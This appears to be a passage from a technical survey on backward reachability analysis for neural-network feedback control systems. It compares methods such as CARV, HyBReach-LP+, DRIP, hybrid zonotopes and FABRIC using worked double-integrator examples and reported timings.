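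A backward version of TTT would search from the target instead of the initial set. Each new query needs a region for the earliest state in its chain, and TTT can get this region from one concrete step. The search has already produced boxes for the other states, which can serve as tight regions for bounding the dynamics. The time estimate would have to include the extra concrete step.

The estimate would probably also be too low more often than in the forward direction, because the backward sets grow under a stable controller. Jumps further back cover larger regions, so they can take longer per step than the time measured near the target.

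Another problem is that Sidrane and Tumova's proof that TTT always finishes assumes the true set is not empty. Forward sets are never empty, but backward sets can be, and the solver would then wait for a feasible solution that doesn't exist. A backward version should also end the analysis if the solver proves that there is no feasible solution.

CARV would instead check whether a backward box overlaps the starting set. Each obstacle needs its own run, because a single target box around both of the robot's obstacles would also contain the free space between them. The double integrator's velocity limit is harder to handle because the unsafe region includes every velocity below −1, so the target would extend to the edge of the operating region.

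CARV would save the most when the backward boxes stay clear of the starting set. In the safety check by Rober and colleagues on the nonlinear ground robot, all nine concrete boxes stayed clear, so CARV would have taken no symbolic steps. It would save less when the backward sets keep growing, because their boxes tend to keep overlapping the starting set once they reach it. A forward box that touches an obstacle, by contrast, may be clear again a few steps later, once the vehicle has passed.

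An example is the double integrator with u = −0.5x − v, where the vehicle again starts near x = 0 with a velocity between 14 and 16. The table gives the half-widths in position and velocity that a backward version of CARV would compute with a four-step horizon, an exact encoding of the network and a depth limit of at least 4.

| Steps back | Concrete box | Symbolic box from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
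| 1 | (2, 5) | not needed | clear |
| 2 | (10, 19) | (10, 11) | clear after refinement |
| 3 | (22, 53) | (22, 13) | clear after refinement |
| 4 | (26, 83) | (26, 17) | still overlaps |

CARV has to refine every box after the first. At step 4 it would also waste a query, because it tries a symbolic step from the two-step box before trying one from the target. That query gives (106, 115), which is looser than the concrete box computed from the tight three-step box. The published algorithm replaces the old box with the new one even when the new one is looser. Keeping the intersection of the two would avoid this loss of tightness with almost no extra computation.

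The four-step box from the target is the tightest possible, so no choice of symbolic steps can make the last check pass. The failure is still a false alarm, because after four steps the vehicle's velocity is between about −1.25 and −1.09, just outside the target. A feasibility query from the starting set would prove this, so a backward version of CARV could try one before reporting a failure.

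## Splitting sets, richer shapes and combined forward and backward analysis

Symbolic steps don't remove shape error, which caused the last false alarm, or loose bounds on the network within a single time step. A tool can reduce these errors by analysing a set in pieces or by storing it in a shape that fits better than a box. It can also use forward analysis for part of the horizon.

### Smaller regions for the network

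A relaxation is usually tighter on a smaller region, so a tool can partition the region R before the second pass of a backward step, then relax the network and solve the optimisation problems on each piece. In the scalar system x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) with target [−1, 1], the control limits gave R = [−1, 3] and the LP returned [−1, 2.2]. Cutting R at its midpoint gives [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The ReLU unit is always on in [1, 3], so its bounds are exact there and the largest possible state is 2. The other piece, [−1, 1], lies entirely inside the true set. Together the pieces give the correct answer, [−1, 2], but this takes twice as many LPs.

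Rober and colleagues put one new box around all the pieces before taking the next step back. This partitioning reduces the relaxation error but leaves the box's shape error unchanged. They say that it also reduces the error from using boxes, but it can do so only indirectly, by producing a tighter box that passes fewer extra states to later steps.

To reduce shape error, the tool has to keep the pieces apart. For example, the one-step backward set of the folded loop x' = |x| − 2 for the target [−0.5, 0.5] consists of the intervals [−2.5, −1.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. If the tool cuts the region at 0 and keeps two results, it gets both intervals exactly and can certify a vehicle that starts at 0. A single box around both intervals contains 0 and raises a false alarm. However, each separate piece needs its own analysis at the next step. If the tool divides each piece into r parts at every step and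 never merges any, it may have up to rᵏ pieces after k steps.

### Guided pieces and the quadrotor

A uniform grid spends much of its effort in places where it can't change the answer. Only the pieces that push out a side of the final box matter. The guided partitioning of Rober and colleagues looks for these pieces as follows:

1. Draw random states from R, simulate them, and put a box Q around those that reach the target.
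2. Take the piece that extends furthest from Q. If it contains successful samples, cut it so that they all end up in the same part. Otherwise cut it in half.
3. Sort the new pieces by their distance from Q and repeat. Stop when the budget of pieces runs out, or when the furthest piece is too small to cut or contains no state that satisfies the constraints.

Q lies inside the tightest box, so cutting within it cannot help. The samples influence only where the tool cuts, and the LPs still provide the bounds, so an unlucky set of samples can waste time but cannot make the result unsafe.

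On the double integrator with the trained controller, guided partitioning took 2 seconds to reach the lowest error that a 100 by 100 grid could achieve. A uniform 12 by 12 grid took 5 seconds and did not reach that error.

The saving is much larger in six dimensions. Rober and colleagues tested their linearised quadrotor, which has to steer round an obstacle over a six-step horizon, with a controller of two layers of 20 ReLU units. The coarsest uniform grid that certified safety split each state variable into five parts, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 pieces. They then added their improvements one at a time.

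| Configuration | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Uniform pieces | 3,796 |
| Similar LPs solved as one parametrised problem | 2,064 |
| LPs that cannot change the box skipped as well | 1,365 |
| Guided pieces as well | 28 |

The two solver improvements together cut the analysis time by 64%, and guided partitioning then made the analysis another 49 times faster. Guided partitioning was limited to 750 pieces, about a twentieth as many as the uniform grid. On a system with 12 state variables, a uniform grid of the same resolution would have 244 million pieces.

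All four configurations used HyBReach-LP, which keeps the full chain of constraints to the target, so partitioning and symbolic steps work together. Partitioning was still needed, since coarser uniform grids failed. On this problem, showing that the first box lies inside the target is enough for a proof. That box is only one step back, so there is no chain to extend, and the tool can tighten the box only by improving the bounds on the network.

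### Splitting the target as well

Even a very fine grid left some error in HyBReach-LP, because the grid does not tighten the relaxations for the later steps on the way to the target. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) removes this limit by splitting the target too. HyBReach-LP+ runs a separate backward analysis for each piece of the target, with guided partitioning within each analysis. A smaller target has smaller backward boxes, so the relaxations are tighter at every step.

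For the double integrator with u = −0.5x − v, splitting the target square into quarters lowers the largest velocity in the two-step symbolic box from 13 to about 11.2, where the correct limit is 11. Both values use an exact first arrow and CROWN's lines over the one-step box. The upper right quarter, where x and v both lie between 0 and 1, gives the largest velocity of the four. Its one-step box is [−2, 0] × [0, 5], on which the true control lies between −5 and 1. CROWN's lines leave a band at most 2 wide there, compared with 6 on the full box.

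Keeping the results for the four quarters separate also reduces the shape error. One step back, the single box has an area of 40, while the true set has an area of 16. The four smaller boxes cover 28 and leave out the troublesome corner (2, 5).

Splitting the target is a poor substitute for symbolic steps, though. If the network is exact and the tool takes only concrete steps, dividing the target into m parts along each axis gives a largest velocity of 11 + 8/m after two steps and 17 + 290/m after four. Getting within 1 of the correct four-step limit, 17, would take 290 parts per axis, or 84,100 analyses, whereas one symbolic step of depth 4 gives that limit exactly.

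Rober and colleagues tested the combination on the double integrator with the trained controller, averaging the final error after five steps over five random targets. Splitting only the target worked worst, because the regions from the control limits stayed large. Splitting only those regions helped up to a point, but the error had stopped falling by 144 guided pieces. With 16 target pieces and 9 guided pieces for each, also 144 in total, the error was close to zero. The combined strategy reduced the error by almost a factor of ten for the same computing time. When they fixed the number of target pieces at four and kept adding guided pieces, the error again stopped falling, but at a lower level.

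They also replaced the boxes with rotated rectangles, which fit slanted sets better, but the error still levelled off above zero. A better but still imperfect shape is therefore not enough to eliminate the error when the later relaxations are loose. The main experiment measures error against the tightest box, so its results don't show how much shape error the separate target pieces removed.

### Polytopes from the sides of the target

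A polytope can have slanted sides, so it can follow a sheared set that a box cannot. The difficulty is choosing the directions of the sides. DRIP, by Everett and colleagues, gets them from the target. Suppose the target is the set of states with A_T·x' ≤ b_T. DRIP applies CROWN to the whole closed loop, including the linear dynamics, and obtains a matrix M and a vector n with

Mx + n ≤ A_T·x'

for every x in the current region. Any state x that leads into the target must then satisfy

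Mx ≤ b_T − n.

These inequalities, together with those of the current region, describe the new polytope. DRIP solves LPs only for the first box, which comes from the control limits. It then relaxes the loop again over the new polytope, adds another set of inequalities, and repeats.

CROWN normally needs a box as its region, and putting a box around the polytope would lose part of the gain. DRIP avoids this by listing the polytope's corners and writing each state as a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The minimum of a linear expression over these weights is its smallest value at any corner, so the bounds remain easy to compute. To implement this, DRIP adds the matrix of corners as a linear layer in front of the closed loop. A variant called DRIP-HPoly relaxes over a surrounding box instead, which may be preferable in higher dimensions because it doesn't have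 to find the corners.

The two-unit network for u = −0.5x − v shows what this extra layer can gain. Start from the one-step box with half-widths (2, 5), and use the constant 0 as the lower line for both ReLU units. The first round adds the inequality

|0.875x + 0.75v| ≤ 2.5,

which cuts off the corners (2, 5) and (−2, −5) and reduces the area from 40 to about 26. The smallest box around the result is still the original one, so a relaxation over boxes makes no further progress. Over the polytope itself, the control ranges only from about −4.3 to 4.3 instead of from −6 to 6. Further rounds over polytopes bring the area down to about 21, compared with 16 for the true set.

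The choice of lines also matters. If the lower lines have slope 1, the new inequalities hold everywhere in the box, so DRIP removes nothing from it. A more flexible shape tightens the result only if the relaxation produces inequalities that exclude part of the box.

Everett and colleagues needed only about 0.3 seconds to compute the bounds behind their 371-fold reduction in error.

The drawback is that the number of sides grows with each step. In two dimensions, with a square target and five rounds per step, the first polytope can have 4 + 5 × 4 = 24 sides. The next step uses all 24 as directions and can reach 124 sides, and the fifth can reach 15,624. Many of these inequalities may be redundant, but identifying them takes computation. The number of corners is a separate problem, since even a box has 4,096 corners in 12 dimensions.

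DRIP takes concrete steps, using each polytope as the target for the next step. For a linear loop with exact bounds, every polytope equals the true set, so there is no wrapping effect even without symbolic steps. With a relaxed network, the polytopes contain extra states and some error still accumulates. Symbolic steps could reduce this error, since the sides of a polytope are linear constraints and can be included directly in an LP or a MILP. To produce a polytope, the tool would optimise in more directions than the coordinate axes, solving one more problem for each extra side.

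### Hybrid zonotopes: exact sets with binary variables

A single polytope cannot have a dent or a gap, but a hybrid zonotope can. An ordinary zonotope consists of the points

c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ, with every ξᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is its centre and the vectors g₁, …, gₘ are its generators. A hybrid zonotope adds generators whose coefficients may only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one convex piece, possibly empty, so q binary coefficients can describe a union of up to 2^q pieces. For the folded loop, both intervals fit into one short formula:

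0.5ξ + 2β, with ξ between −1 and 1 and β equal to −1 or 1.

Zhang and colleagues use hybrid zonotopes to represent exactly the backward sets of linear systems with ReLU controllers. They first describe the network's graph, the set of all pairs (x, u) of a state x and its control u = π(x). The graph of one ReLU unit consists of two line segments, so one binary coefficient can select between them. Joining the units layer by layer gives the graph of the whole network. The backward set consists of every state x whose pair (x, u) satisfies Ax + Bu ∈ T, where T is the target set. Computing it requires only stacking matrices, with no optimisation, and the result can serve as the target for the next step. Control limits can also be represented exactly by adding two ReLU layers that clip the network's output.

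Each step back adds one binary coefficient, six continuous ones and five equations per ReLU unit, so the size of the description grows linearly with the number of steps. Often, most combinations of binary values are impossible. For example, the five-step pendulum set has 60 binary coefficients, but only 31 combinations give a non-empty piece.

Zhang and colleagues computed 50 exact backward sets for the pendulum in 0.9 seconds. The piece-by-piece method of Vincent and Schwager took 70 seconds to find the same sets. This comparison covers only building the sets, and using a hybrid zonotope to check safety also requires a search. On a double integrator, building five sets took 0.007 seconds, but checking them against the starting states took 0.56 seconds because the check requires a MILP at every step.

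The equations in a k-step hybrid zonotope describe the same runs as a symbolic step of depth k with an exact network. Checking whether the set meets X₀ amounts to a feasibility query, and finding its smallest bounding box amounts to a symbolic step. Hybrid zonotopes therefore remove both accumulated error and shape error, but they only postpone the search over on-off patterns until someone uses the set.

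### Making hybrid zonotopes smaller

A controller with 100 ReLU units can add as many as 100 binary coefficients per step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) reduces this number in two ways, both of which bring back some error.

The first is to merge hidden units whose outputs have similar ranges. A tolerance sets how far apart the ranges may be. The method removes these units and gives the next layer an interval in place of their exact outputs, which loses the connection between the outputs and the state. For example, if two units rise together and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the increases cancel in the real network but not in the reduced one.

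The second is to replace the two segments of a ReLU graph with the triangle they span, which needs no binary coefficient. A parameter between 0 and 1 restricts this to units whose input range is lopsided enough. The triangle rises at most 0.9 above the ReLU for a unit with input between −1 and 9, compared with 2.5 for one with input between −5 and 5, so relaxing the lopsided unit loses less precision. In the folded loop, letting β take any value between −1 and 1 would fill the gap and return the single interval [−2.5, 2.5].

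If both parameters are 0, the sets remain exact. The experiments used a ground robot with four state variables and a 100-unit controller. In forward analysis, merging reduced the network to between 1 and 13 units per step, but the computation took 63 and 70 seconds for two tolerances, compared with 47 seconds without merging. Smaller sets may still save time in later safety checks, which these times don't include. In backward analysis, a larger tolerance gave looser sets, but after two steps they were still more accurate than the boxes from BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP.

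Hybrid zonotopes have flat sides, so they cannot represent the backward sets of nonlinear dynamics exactly. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* encloses the dynamics in a union of polytopes, for example with OVERT's bounds, and represents a ReLU network exactly. It then uses the first backward sets to find smaller regions and bounds the dynamics again on those. For a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, repeating this refinement more than once did not reduce the error of the five-step set. The method draws boxes around the sets only to find the smaller regions, so the corners of a box never become part of the next target, but the error from enclosing the dynamics still carries over from step to step.

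### FABRIC: meeting forward analysis part of the way

FABRIC, by Akinwande and colleagues, divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the starting set and B backward steps from the target, with F + B = T. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe target, it checks that no forward set up to time F intersects the target, and that the forward set at time F intersects none of the backward sets for 0 to B steps. A run that enters the target by time F would violate the first condition, and a run that enters it later would violate the second.

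Combining forward and backward analysis can clear a false alarm that no backward box can clear alone. Take the double integrator with u = −0.5x − v again, with the vehicle starting at x = 0 and a velocity between 14 and 16. The tightest four-step backward box overlaps these states. After three exact forward steps, the vehicle's position is between about 2.19 and 2.5, while the one-step backward box covers only positions from −2 to 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the vehicle is safe at step 4. Comparing the sets after two forward steps would not work, because the forward set then lies well inside the two-step backward box. Forward analysis alone would also succeed here, so the example shows why the meeting point should be chosen carefully, but not that the two analyses should always be combined.

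The paper defines concrete, symbolic and mixed versions of the backward analysis, but its experiments used only symbolic backward steps. In the joint runs, the forward analysis used both concrete and symbolic steps.

Joining the two directions shortens each chain of approximations, because error from the starting set builds up over only F steps and error from the target over only B. It does not necessarily reduce the number of boxes at which error is passed on. For the car, Akinwande and colleagues used 47 forward steps, in four blocks of 10 and one of 7, followed by three backward steps. Their earlier forward analysis of the 50-step problem used five blocks of 10. The joint run also has five forward blocks, but the last is three steps shorter, and a backward problem covers those three steps. Splitting a deep problem into two shallow ones in this way may take much less time to solve.

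The table gives times in seconds for the medium-sized controllers. One forward run can prove both that the system avoids danger and that it reaches its goal, while FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each.

| System | Forward only | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Car | 1,158 | 260 | 261 | 521 |
| Attitude model | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 | 10,808 |

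FABRIC was slower than forward analysis on TORA, where the forward problem was already easy. On the car, it was more than twice as fast even when the times for both properties were added together, and with the largest controller it proved the avoid property seven times faster. On the attitude model, it saved time only if the analyst needed the avoid property alone. These sums may count shared forward work twice, in which case a tool that reused that work would be faster.

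These figures compare how long the analyses took, not how tight their results were, and they include no case where the joint analysis proved something that forward analysis could not. In every joint run, Akinwande and colleagues used forward analysis for at least three quarters of the horizon.

### Under-approximations for reaching a goal

To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC checks that the forward set at time F lies inside an under-approximation of the goal's backward set. Here, errors shrink the backward set instead of enlarging it, because repeated steps from a set that is too small omit more and more states that do reach the goal.

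FABRIC starts from the over-approximating box and looks for a smaller box inside it. One method shrinks the box towards its centre. Another samples states, keeps those that reach the goal, and finds the largest box inside their convex hull. A third looks for the largest box that contains none of the failed samples. Samples alone can't prove that every state in a box reaches the goal, so FABRIC accepts a candidate only if forward analysis proves it. This analysis can use symbolic steps, which make it less likely to reject a valid candidate because the forward boxes are too loose.

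BURNS, by Sidrane and Tumova, finds its under-approximations by solving MILPs built from bounds on the dynamics, and uses ideas from robustness tests for image classifiers. A proof shows that its sets are valid, so BURNS does not run a separate forward check.

Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented BURNS to compare it with FABRIC. With the small TORA controller, BURNS found a box about 1.7 times as large as FABRIC's best, but took 33 seconds, compared with 9 for FABRIC. On the car, BURNS returned no box with positive volume for any of the three controllers, while all of FABRIC's methods found one. On the attitude model, only FABRIC produced boxes, and its convex-hull method took about an hour and a half for each.
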